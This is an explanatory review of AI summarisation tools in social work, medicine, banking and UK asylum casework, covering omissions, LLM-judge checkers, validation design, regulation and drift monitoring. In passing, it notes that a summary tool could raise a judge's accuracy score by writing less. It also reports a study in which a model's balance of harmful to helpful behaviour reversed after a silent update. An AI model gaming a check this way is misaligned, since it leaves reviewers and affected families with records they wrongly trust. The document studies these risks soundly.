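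Imogen Parker (2026), in an article also called *Scribe and prejudice?*, adds that a slight but persistent gender bias would be harder for a social worker to spot than a false statement. Rickman needed thousands of summaries to detect Gemma's bias, so someone reading a single summary could hardly find it.

None of the interviewees said AI errors had got into their own records, because they felt confident that they caught them. But some were worried about errors they saw in their colleagues' work. If those colleagues were equally confident, some of that confidence must be misplaced.

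Social workers accepted full responsibility for the summaries, and the companies the institute interviewed also expected them to do the checking. But the study found that views of the tools' reliability and of the human reviewer's role "vary significantly", a finding quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. BASW reports that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for a tool's errors, but it is less clear who would be accountable if a false record led to a wrong decision about somebody's care. Bruff asked whether responsibility should stay with the social worker or extend as far as the companies that build the underlying models.

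Parker argues that frontline staff may be taking on risks they can't assess or control. At a minimum, a council that holds Ruth responsible for every sentence should give her time to check each one. Parker warns that councils could instead fill the time the tools save, for example by increasing caseloads.

Interviews like these show that errors occur but not how often. The councils' own evaluations don't establish the error rate either, because they mostly measure time saved rather than the quality of records. Yet 85 local authorities were using one of the tools in 2025, according to Parker.

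### Checking a summary claim by claim

Software can check far more summaries than people can. The usual checker is an LLM judge, a language model that compares a summary with its transcript and flags problems. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in health care, describes one that evaluated summaries of health records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took around ten minutes. The judge's scores agreed closely with the physicians'.

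One common method works in three steps:

1. Split the summary into claims that can each be true or false by themselves.
2. Find the passages of the transcript that bear on each claim, and decide whether they support it.
3. Combine the results into a score, such as the share of claims that the transcript supports.

Ruth's draft contains about six claims. The transcript supports four of them: that Mina said Daniel hadn't visited since March, that Sam is sleeping badly, that he is tired at school, and that Ruth will contact the school on Thursday. It doesn't support the claim about the domestic abuse support group. The claim that Sam "said that he feels safe" could be judged supported or unsupported, so the draft scores four or five out of six.

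If the tool then deletes the mention of the support group and changes Sam's answer to "mm-hm", the draft scores 100%, even though it still doesn't mention that Daniel came on Sunday. This method only checks what the summary contains, so a tool could improve its score by writing less.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checked statements in AI-written clinical text against the patient's health records instead of a transcript. The system agreed with clinicians on about 93% of the statements. That is a good result for statements in the text, but it does not measure whether anything was left out. Agreement can also look high when errors are rare. If 90% of statements are true, a checker that approves everything will agree with a perfect reviewer 90% of the time.

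NatWest's checker, DreamCatcher, first extracts 18 types of detail from the summary, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and looks for each one in the transcript. When a detail doesn't match, the software finds the transcript passages closest in meaning to the summary sentence that contains it. Another model then checks whether that sentence follows logically from the transcript, and a final layer combines the results into a score.

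This design suits a bank, where a wrong amount or date may be the most serious error. It would probably work less well for Ruth. The only name in "Mina attends a domestic abuse support group" is in the transcript, so the sentence might never reach the later layers.

Gupta and colleagues report that DreamCatcher classified 75 of 76 items correctly, but only six or seven of these were hallucinations. Even if it caught six out of six, its true detection rate could be about 60%. The bank found more hallucinations in summaries of short conversations, so it stopped summarising conversations under three minutes or 50 words. To detect omissions, it tracks whether expected themes appear across its summaries. This could reveal that the tool has stopped recording customers' requests, but not that one customer's request is missing.

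### Why LLM judges overlook omissions

To measure how well LLM judges find omissions, Fox and colleagues needed notes that certainly lacked a particular fact. Notes written by clinicians were a poor starting point. AI models compared 98 such notes from public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

The researchers therefore had models list the facts in each transcript and repair the notes to match. They then made copies of the notes with one error each. The main test used 293 copies with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. Removing a fact completely was hard because the notes repeat facts, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed the checks.

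They tried eight versions of an LLM judge. Some had instructions to check only accuracy, while others also checked for anything important that was missing. Some answered yes or no and others gave a score from 0 to 10. Some gave one answer per note, and others gave eight that the researchers then combined. The main measure, paired discrimination, compares a judge's score for the flawed note with its score for the clean one:

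Pr(flawed note scores lower) + ½ × Pr(both score the same)

On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content. On omissions they scored 0.50 to 0.63, which is at best a little better than chance.

In everyday use, the judge has a single note and no clean copy to compare it with. The judge with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes-or-no judges that checked for missing information flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones.

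Omissions are probably harder for a model to catch because they leave no text to check. The model has to work out what should be there before it can notice that something is missing. People face the same difficulty, but the physicians who reviewed patient messages missed omissions no more often than false statements.

Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. Composo, the company that Fox and colleagues work for, uses a judge whose instructions state that omissions are not errors. Deleting that rule didn't help, but adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%. In a smaller test, letting a model reason at length before answering raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67.

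Detection also depends on the choice of model. A recent Gemini model, given the same instructions as one of the eight judges, flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of clean ones. Its paired score was still much lower for omissions (0.68) than for added or altered content (0.96). Newer models may therefore find more omissions but still detect them less well than added or altered content.

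### Listing the facts first

Judges did better when they listed the facts in the transcript before checking the note. For Ruth's visit, the list would include "Daniel came to the flat on Sunday", and the judge would then check whether the summary contains that specific fact. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* similarly uses a panel of language models to check summaries for key facts, and reports that the panel can replicate expert judgment.

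Fox and colleagues tested two ways of checking a note for missing facts. In the longer one, a model lists the facts from the consultation, about 39 on average, without seeing the note. Another step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A model then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the software flags the note if a critical fact is missing. In the shorter one, a model lists and checks the facts in response to a single prompt, and can reason at length.

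| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | not compared here |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

Both are clear improvements, though even the better one missed almost two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Both did better on critical omissions, of which the separate steps flagged 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. For a service the size of NatWest's, with 12,000 conversations a month, the separate steps would cost about $5,400 a month and the single prompt about $550. For the extra money, the separate steps provide a more useful flag, with the missing fact and a quote from the transcript, while the single prompt returns only a score.

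The list alone accounts for roughly a third of the improvement. An ordinary judge that was given the list but still asked for one overall score had a paired score of 0.63 on omissions, compared with 0.79 for a method that gave a verdict on each fact. An overall score hides an omission because one missing fact out of 38 barely changes it. The software therefore has to act on a single missing fact, however complete the rest of the note is.

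Checking for missing facts doesn't find invented ones, since a summary can make up a support group and still include every fact on the list. The method with separate steps scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, worse than all eight ordinary judges. An organisation that uses this method needs another checker for false statements. The single prompt doesn't have this weakness, as it scored 0.98 on the same content.

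Neither method reliably detected a removed fact when the note still stated it somewhere else, usually under another heading. The separate steps flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. If Daniel's visit were missing from the section on risks but appeared under Sam's sleep, both methods would probably pass the summary.

These results come from artificial errors, and the researchers used related models to build the test and to run the method that uses separate steps, which could favour that method. A physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which this method and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judge had produced which output, and sided with the method every time. The sample is small, though, and no clinician outside the team has checked the judges' output.

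### What happened on real notes

Fox and colleagues then ran their checkers on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes in their earlier audit. Of these, 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with an omission, but also 44.2% of the others. The separate steps flagged 51.7% and 22.4%, respectively.

False alarms were therefore seven or eight times as common with real notes as with artificial ones, partly because real notes leave out more. The separate steps found an average of two missing facts per real note and 1.1 per artificial note. Many of the "false" alarms may also be real omissions that the audit's strict rule had excluded, so the actual false-alarm rates are probably lower.

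The single prompt's false-alarm rate also ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a council can't simply adopt a threshold from a published test or from another council that uses a different tool. When the researchers reset the threshold on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of those without one.

The usefulness of a flag depends on how common omissions are. Suppose 15 of 100 summaries have an omission, and a checker flags 60% of those 15 and half of the rest. It would produce 9 true flags and about 42 false ones. Someone would have to read about 51 summaries to find 9 omissions, and the other 6 would go unnoticed. The table also shows how the tested checkers would do on the same 100 summaries if they performed as they did on the real notes.

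| Checker | Omissions found, out of 15 | False flags, out of 85 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 9 | 42 | 17% |
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 4 | 8 | 35% |
| Separate steps | 8 | 19 | 29% |
| Single prompt, original threshold | 13 | 38 | 25% |
| Single prompt, reset threshold | 5 | 4 | 52% |

A hospital might accept 38 false flags to find 13 omissions if a missed allergy could kill someone, but a social work team with no spare time would probably start ignoring the flags. The reset threshold is much more manageable, but it misses two-thirds of the omissions.

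With the separate steps, the absence of a flag lowers the chance of an omission only from 15% to about 10%. Of the 100 summaries, 73 would have no flag, and about 7 of those would still have an omission, so a reviewer who skims unflagged summaries could easily miss more than the checker finds.

### Using a checker alongside a reviewer

A reviewer can act faster on a flag that names the missing fact than on a low score. Ruth could deal with "Daniel came on Sunday: not in the summary" in seconds, but would have to go back to the whole transcript if she had only a score of 8 out of 10. Of the real notes with a verified omission, the separate steps flagged 45, and in 34 of these at least one of the facts they named appeared to match the omission.

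It is still unclear whether flagging possible errors improves the final record. *CARE* (2026), the source of the 50.4% detection figure above, describes software that flags possible omissions and hallucinations. In a preliminary experiment, three clinicians reviewed documents with or without the flags, assigned at random. The clinicians independently highlighted 52.2% of the passages that the software had flagged as omissions, so the flags could have directed them to the rest. But when the flags were on, an omission counted as found if either the clinician or the software had marked it, so the result doesn't show whether the clinicians acted on the flags.

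Reviewers could also use the checker's method. Before opening the draft, Ruth could write down the three most important things she learned from the visit, which would surely include "Daniel was here on Sunday", and then look for each one in the summary. This takes about a minute, but it would need testing.

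## How should a tool be validated for one particular setting, and by whom?

Reviewers and checking software both miss errors, so an organisation needs to know how many errors a tool makes before its staff rely on it. The organisation can't learn this from a good result elsewhere. Domain-specific validation means testing a tool under conditions like those in which it will be used, with similar conversations, users and consequences.

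Suppose Ruth's council buys an AI scribe that did well in a trial with family doctors. The trial showed that the tool could recognise the names of common medicines, but Ruth needs it to recognise the names of Mina's relatives and "section 47", the legal basis for a child protection enquiry in England. Most of the consultations had two speakers, whereas a home visit can involve a whole family. A doctor's note can usually leave out who came to the flat on Sunday, but that is the most important fact in Ruth's note. A pharmacist may also query a wrong dose, whereas nobody who reads Ruth's record later is likely to notice that Daniel's visit is missing.

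### Adapting a scribe to intensive care

Conversations can differ greatly even between two parts of the same hospital. In a clinic, one clinician usually talks to one patient in a private room. On an intensive care round, doctors, nurses, pharmacists and respiratory therapists discuss each patient in an open area, often interrupting each other, and another team may be talking nearby. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt language models to write the daily notes from such rounds.

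Researchers used transcripts of simulated rounds based on real cases. Physicians split each case into separate details, about 100 on average, and counted how many the note got right. The researchers first adjusted their prompt on a single case, using several models. One revision, which told the models to review the whole transcript and leave nothing out, raised one model's accuracy from 57% to 61% but lowered another's from 66% to 43%. Chance may explain part of this because they used only one case, but a buyer can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

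They then tested the final prompt on five cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 69% of the details right and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 80%. The newer model omitted fewer details (9% compared with 22%), but its notes were twice as long, at about 1,090 words. They also contained more unsupported statements (3.9% compared with 1.3%), though this difference could be due to chance. Both models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

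The template caused some of those statements. To reduce omissions, the researchers had added headings for most organ systems, and the models sometimes wrote plans for systems that nobody had discussed. One note stated that the patient didn't need a transfusion, although the team had never mentioned one. A clinic that writes short notes about one complaint might never have seen this problem.

The physicians judged that nearly all the errors could cause slight harm at most. This is encouraging, but five cases are too few to show much about rare, serious errors. One of the five had also been used to adjust the prompt, and the physicians knew which model had written each note. The researchers had checked the transcripts by hand, so the test left out much of the difficulty of a noisy ward. They describe their results as preliminary and plan to test speech recognition and real rounds next.

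### The Home Office pilot

Caseworkers use asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, to help decide whether somebody may stay in the country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of a tool that summarises these transcripts. The pilot ran in two decision-making units, which the department chose because they were available.

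The pilot had two phases of eight weeks each. In May and June 2024, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 worked without it. Together the participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

Participants with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Participants recorded their own times, and the Home Office doesn't explain how it decided who would get the tool, so some of the difference may come from the people or the cases.

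To check for harm in the pilot, quality assessors reviewed a sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion in both groups. The Home Office also compared the outcomes of claims for the most common nationality and found no significant difference. It had too few cases to test other characteristics fully, so this comparison could easily have missed a tool that summarised interviews badly for people of other nationalities.

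Only 26 people answered the Home Office's survey after the first phase. Of these, 23% (probably six people) weren't fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought the summaries gave them the right amount of information. The second survey got six replies, which the Home Office left out of its analysis.

To keep the pilot technically simple, the designers also left references to the transcript out of the summaries, and some users said this limited the time they saved. Missing references are a nuisance when checking a summary of a ten-minute consultation, but they can make a claim very hard to check against a 50-page transcript.

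The largest limitation is that technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it, and removed 9% because of inaccurate or missing information. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. This was a sensible way to protect the applicants, but it means the results for time, confidence and quality exclude the tool's worst summaries.

Suppose the tool summarises 100 interviews. In the pilot, caseworkers would have received 91 summaries, all approved by a specialist. Without that check, they would receive all 100, including nine unmarked summaries that a specialist would have rejected. The pilot can't show how often caseworkers would spot such summaries, or what would happen to the claim if they didn't. The 23-minute figure also excludes the specialists' time. The Home Office could have learned more by giving caseworkers rejected summaries of closed or invented cases,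 where mistakes couldn't affect anyone's claim.

The pilot measured how long caseworkers took, not how much they read, so it is also unclear what they skipped. Ministers say that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, and concludes that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes a little too far, because people can read faster when they already know what a document is about. None of the 11 people the Home Office interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but they may not have been able to tell.

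The Home Office described the pilot as small and recommended a full evaluation after deployment. It began giving the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. When an MP asked that month about validation and error rates, the minister repeated the pilot's figures (Home Office, *Asylum*, 2026).

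Checks after the rollout gave worse results. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 22% failed a first review and 30 (15%) failed a second. The specialists may have used different criteria from the pilot's, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the pilot's 9% is a poor guide to the summaries that caseworkers now receive.

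### A validation procedure

Ruth's council can avoid most of these problems if it plans the test before it buys a tool. It should test exactly what its staff will use, including the phones, the speech recognition, the template and the version of the language model. If it started from clean transcripts, as the intensive care study did, it would miss errors caused by a television in the background.

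The council then needs **representative conversations**. It could record ordinary visits with the families' agreement while social workers write their records as usual, so that no test summary affects anyone's case. The sample should include long visits, angry ones and ones with several children, roughly as often as they occur in practice. Families who agree to a recording may have calmer visits than those who refuse, and teams that volunteer may have more time to speak clearly. The council should also use different conversations for adjusting the template and for the final test. Otherwise the results may overstate how well the tool summarises new conversations.

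Ordinary visits may contain few of the situations that matter most, so the council should also **plant hard cases**. Actors could perform a visit in which:

- a mother contradicts herself about when her former partner last came;
- a teacher and the former partner have the same first name;
- a child answers an important question with "mm-hm";
- the social worker suggests a plan and then withdraws it;
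- nobody answers a question about violence.

The council knows what a good summary of each scene must contain, so it can count the failures exactly. It should report these results separately, because mixing them with those from the ordinary visits would distort the overall error rate. The supplier shouldn't see the scripts in advance.

Next, reviewers need a **written review standard** before they see any results. It should define what counts as an error and list the facts a summary must include. The three physicians in the intensive care study agreed only moderately about whether a detail was right, omitted or wrong (0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but much better about how much harm an error could do (0.91). The definition of an error therefore probably needs the most work.

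The standard should grade errors by severity, as Asgari and colleagues did when they separated major errors from minor ones. A social work version might look like this:

| Grade | Meaning | Example from Ruth's visit |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Could lead to a wrong decision about someone's safety, care or rights | The summary leaves out that Daniel came on Sunday |
| Moderate | Would mislead a colleague or delay something that needs doing | "School contacted", when Ruth has only promised to ring |
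| Minor | Makes the record harder to use but no less accurate | A sentence about the weather |

The rule for passing or failing a summary matters as much as the grades. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's rule for its checks after the rollout, under which a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. Markers also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score for that can't fail a summary by itself. Under a rule like that, a draft that left out Daniel's visit could pass if everything else in it was accurate.

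At least two people should check each summary against the recording, without knowing which tool or person wrote it, and then discuss their disagreements. The council should count errors in the draft to assess the tool, and again in the version the social worker files to see how many end up in families' records.

A **human-written comparison** shows whether the tool would make those records better or worse. Social workers should write notes on some of the same visits under their normal conditions, at the end of the day if that is when they usually write them. The 80% accuracy in the intensive care study may be less poor than it sounds. Verma and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainee doctors' written notes for rounds lacked 22.9% of the data. The two figures measure different things, so they can't show which method is better.

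The council should also break down the results by group, such as people who speak with a strong accent or through an interpreter. Swap tests can help where a group has too few real visits.

Finally, everyone involved should **agree the limits before the test**, because people will be tempted to explain away a bad result once a council has paid for a tool and told its staff about it. The limits might cover the rate of serious errors in filed records, the rate of omissions compared with social workers' own notes, and the largest acceptable gap between groups. The plan should also state what happens if the tool fails. For example, the council could restrict it to meetings between professionals, or ask the supplier to fix it and then repeat the test on new conversations.

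### How many summaries to test

Suppose reviewers check 300 filed summaries and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, and errors were independent, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so the council can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. A council that files 20,000 summaries a year could still have up to 200 with a serious error. As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no errors, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of summaries. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 clean summaries.

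A test this strict will also reject good tools. If a tool's true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing 300 summaries without one. The council could allow one serious error and still rule out a rate above 1%, but it would need 473 summaries. It should choose between these tests before it starts, because adding more summaries after an unlucky error would make the limit meaningless.

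For commoner errors, the council will want to estimate the rate itself. The number of summaries it needs is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected rate and d is the acceptable margin of error, with 95% confidence. To measure a rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points, the council needs

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456

summaries. Halving the margin to one point would take about 1,825. These are totals for one tool and one setting, and measuring the rate in each group as precisely would take about as many summaries per group.

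Counting details doesn't solve this problem. The five intensive care cases contained about 500 details between them, but details from the same conversation share the same speakers and illness, so they are much weaker evidence about other patients than 500 details from 500 conversations would be. Similarly, 456 visits by three social workers mostly show how well the tool works for those three.

If each visit lasts half an hour and two reviewers listen to the whole recording, checking 456 summaries takes 456 hours, or about 12 weeks of one person's full-time work. A small council may not be able to afford this. Several councils that use the same tool and template could share one large test, and each could add a smaller check of its own accents, place names and types of visit.

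### Checking each summary when someone uses it

The Harvard computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman doubt that testing in advance can keep up with new uses of language models. They make this argument in *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article in ETHOS, the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College. Older summarisation software did one narrow job, such as condensing short news articles, so developers could test it on that job. A language model can summarise almost anything, and officials keep finding new uses for it. Doshi-Velez and Glassman point out that even similar uses, such as summarising meetings for two different agencies, are quite different tasks for the software.

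Doshi-Velez and Glassman add that a good summary depends on who needs it and why. A meeting summary that records the final agreement but drops the objections suits someone who has to carry out the decision, but not someone who has to review it. Users may not know what they need until they start reading. For these reasons, Doshi-Velez and Glassman think testing a tool in advance can show that it is bad but not that it is good, though they still want agencies to run such tests.

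Their main proposal is to help users check each summary as they use it, much as a spelling checker underlines a doubtful word and leaves the decision to the writer. They worry most about omissions. In one example, a case worker misjudges how much time and money a person has because the summary left out that the person cares for a chronically ill relative. The software could summarise what it left out, or sort the omitted passages into groups for the user to skim. The user might then skip a group of greetings but notice a concern that should have been in the summary.

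This could help Ruth, who would probably notice "He was here Sunday" if the tool displayed every omitted remark about Daniel together. The grouping would have to be good, because a summary leaves out most of a visit. But the article describes a design and doesn't report a trial of it. Reviewers and automated checkers miss many errors, so checking alone isn't enough. Software that sorts omitted passages also needs validation, because it can put the important one in the wrong group.

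The argument about multiplying uses is strongest for occasional tasks. Nobody will review 456 summaries before using a tool to condense the minutes of a staff away day, and a quick check by someone who attended is probably enough. The argument is weaker for home visits and asylum interviews, because an organisation summarises thousands of them with the same template and a mistake can do lasting harm. Doshi-Velez and Glassman accept that very specific uses, such as summaries of highly procedural court hearings, could become trustworthy after enough testing, but they doubt that case reports are that predictable. They may be right, which is a good reason to give Ruth better checking tools, but the council would still need to measure how many serious errors remain after she has used them.

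### What British law requires

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices, which can include software. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance published on 29 July, does not class most ordinary AI scribes (software that writes medical records) as medical devices.

Whether a tool is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states in the instructions, labels and advertising. A tool isn't a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, drafts letters, or suggests clinical codes for conditions somebody named aloud. It is a device if its purpose is to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests without a clinician's approval.

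Two tools that do the same thing can therefore be regulated differently. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises counts as a medical device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A product advertised as having a button that generates suggested diagnoses is still covered by the device rules, even if the manufacturer adds a warning that it isn't for diagnosis.

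This was a change for the NHS. According to *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, NHS England had in effect treated all such products as medical devices. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* adds that suppliers previously had to register their product as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, to join the NHS's supplier list.

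The College objects that these tools do more than transcribe, because they also select what is important enough to include, which can influence a diagnosis or treatment. It also fears that clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility when a summary leaves something out and a patient comes to harm. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports similar dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who say the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess. By contrast, techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation*, a statement from the technology industry's trade body, welcomes the clarity.

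The College is right that summarising involves judgment, such as whether to include both of Mina's statements about Daniel, even if the supplier describes its product as administrative. But Class I registration wouldn't have provided the testing described above, because British law requires an outside body to certify devices only from Class IIa upwards. The main loss is the duties that apply after sale. Manufacturers of medical devices must track how their products perform and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The makers of ordinary scribes now have no such duty under device law, so a hospital that wants incident reports should require them in the contract.

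American and EU device rules also depend largely on what the software is for. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed administrative support software and some patient-record software from the definition of a medical device. Tools that only draft notes have generally reached the market without review by the Food and Drug Administration. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which also applies in Northern Ireland, puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to certify it. The regulation does not cover software with no medical purpose.

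Outside medicine, the EU's AI Act classes systems that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk, which brings duties on accuracy, testing and human oversight. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, and a supplier might argue that its summarisation tool is one of them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems. The Act wouldn't apply to the Home Office's use of its tool in Britain.

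### Who should do the testing

For most AI scribes in England, the work therefore falls to the supplier and the buyer. NHS England divides it between them whether or not the product is a medical device. The supplier must produce a clinical safety case, a documented argument that the product is safe, under the standard DCB0129. The buyer must appoint a clinical safety officer and produce its own safety case for the place where it will use the tool, under the companion standard DCB0160. This includes a log of possible hazards and a monitoring plan. The buyer must also assess the risks to people's data and confirm that the tool works for different accents.

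NHS England tells buyers to ask whether people like the tool's intended users have checked the supplier's error rates. Suppliers on its list must also show a real benefit in the NHS care setting they propose to serve. This second requirement is close to domain-specific validation, but a tool can save time in a setting without being accurate there.

Being on the list doesn't prove either. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England doesn't endorse any of them and checks only that their paperwork is complete. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* describes the list as a store of evidence to support local checks, so somebody at the hospital still has to read that evidence.

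A pilot doesn't exempt anyone from these requirements, and it can last no more than four months. That is enough time for a proper test if the organisation prepares the review standard first, since 456 summaries in four months is about 26 a week. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, tells hospital boards that they remain responsible for using the tools safely. It also advises them to secure contractual rights to deal with changes in the tool, including when the supplier updates the AI model. Given the experience with prompts in intensive care, those rights should include time to repeat the validation before staff use the new version.

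Suppliers know their products best and can run large tests that no single buyer could afford. But they benefit from a good result and don't know what a particular team needs in its records. The buyer should therefore choose the conversations, write the review standard and employ the reviewers. The reviewers should do the same work as the users and shouldn't report to whoever is in charge of buying the tool. For the highest-stakes uses, an outside body should check the method and publish the results.

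The Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce reviewed and agreed the methods of the Home Office tool's pilot, according to the minister's reply. Open Rights Group found no plans for an independent audit, but the inspector of borders and immigration is considering an inspection (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026).

Interviewees could also help test the tool, because they know what they said and which parts mattered most to them. Asylum applicants currently can't see or correct the summaries of their own interviews, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026). A validation study could pay former applicants to do mock interviews and mark what the summaries got wrong or left out. Ruth's council could do the same with parents who have had a social worker.

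## What should be monitored once the tool is in use?

Suppose a tool passes the council's test and social workers start using it in April. By October, the supplier may have switched to another language model, the council may have given the tool to its youth justice team, and social workers who once read every line may be skimming. The test result would then no longer describe the system in use. There is good evidence that models change and some evidence that conversations change, but little on whether reviewers become less careful.

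### How models change without notice

Many summarisation tools probably rely on a language model that another company runs, so either company can change how the tool writes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models change by checking 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. The researchers sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probability the model gave each possible start to its reply. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, but a lasting shift means something has changed.

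At the observed rates, a model service run by the company Fireworks would change about 2.2 times a year, one on Microsoft's Azure 1.3 times, and one run by Chutes 0.8 times. The Azure figure is based on only two changes. The method also can't show whether a change matters, because new hardware can shift the probabilities without making any summary worse.

A provider can point a model name to a newer version without notifying customers, and the model's behaviour can change as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

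A dated version name is safer, but the model behind it may still change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment using the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect that was strong in May was absent from all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, but that is an inference from one case.

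Customers can't easily check which version of a model they are using. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a list of which dated version each general name currently pointed to. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model the company was running was the one in its safety tests.

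No version of a model can be used indefinitely. Gupta and colleagues list three versions of the model behind NatWest's tool that OpenAI scheduled for retirement between September 2024 and February 2025. The bank therefore tests each new model on old conversations, then runs it alongside the current one without showing advisers the new model's results. After that, it moves conversations over a few at a time. If something goes wrong, it can return to the earlier version, provided that version is still available.

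Ruth's council probably can't send the letter "x" to its supplier's model, but it can replay the acted visits from its validation test every month. The council already knows the right answers, and no family's privacy is at stake. If the tool starts leaving out the mother's contradiction, the council will know that something has changed, even if the supplier hasn't announced a change. The supplier shouldn't be able to tell these recordings from real ones.

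### New conversations and less careful reviewers

NatWest also measured a change in what customers talked about. Gupta and colleagues sorted 600,000 sentences from two months of conversations into 77 topics to form a baseline. They compared later conversations with it using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. The statistic rose from 0.027 in early December to 0.046 in late December, then fell to 0.017 by late January. Personal conversations, including those about holiday plans, increased by 15.1%, while those about pensions and retirement fell by 6.2%.

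This was a small, seasonal shift, and the bank doesn't report whether the summaries got worse. A lasting change, such as giving the tool to a new team, could matter much more. Counting topics would also miss some important changes. If more families started using interpreters, the topics might stay the same while the summaries got worse.

Evidence on how reviewers' behaviour changes over time is weaker. Taylor and colleagues found that physicians in California left 14.9% of 960 notes completely unedited, and Harvey and colleagues report 21.1% of 494 notes in Hawaii. These were different clinicians with different patients, so the figures don't show that reviewers edit less over time. Taylor and colleagues warn that physicians' behaviour may change as the tools become routine, but their pilot lasted only two months. A convincing study would give the same reviewers drafts with planted errors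 in their first week and again after a year.

### What each signal misses

The best way to measure errors is to have people who weren't at the visits compare a random sample of summaries with the recordings. If they check both the draft and the filed version, they can see whether the tool is making more errors or the staff who review its drafts are missing more. The sample has to be random because staff who choose their own examples may leave out the rushed visits. Even so, the people checking the sample will miss some errors, and a small sample will contain few of the rarest ones.

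NHS England tells organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The California pilot shows a practical reason for this. The supplier calculated how much of each note physicians had changed, but because of technical problems, it could provide note-level figures for only 960 of 7,545 notes.

Edit rates are easy to collect but, as at NatWest, a low rate can reflect either good drafts or careless review. In California, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice, yet the median quality score was the maximum in both groups. The specialist sample was small, but heavy editing in that group doesn't seem to have meant bad drafts.

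Edits don't always improve a note, either. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors often shortened AI-written notes of simulated consultations, but independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) offers a better measure by separating edits that most clinicians would make, such as adding an omitted consultation, from personal preferences about style. A council could count only the first kind. If Ruth adds Daniel's Sunday visit, she changes only a few words, but the edit matters more than rewriting the whole paragraph about school.

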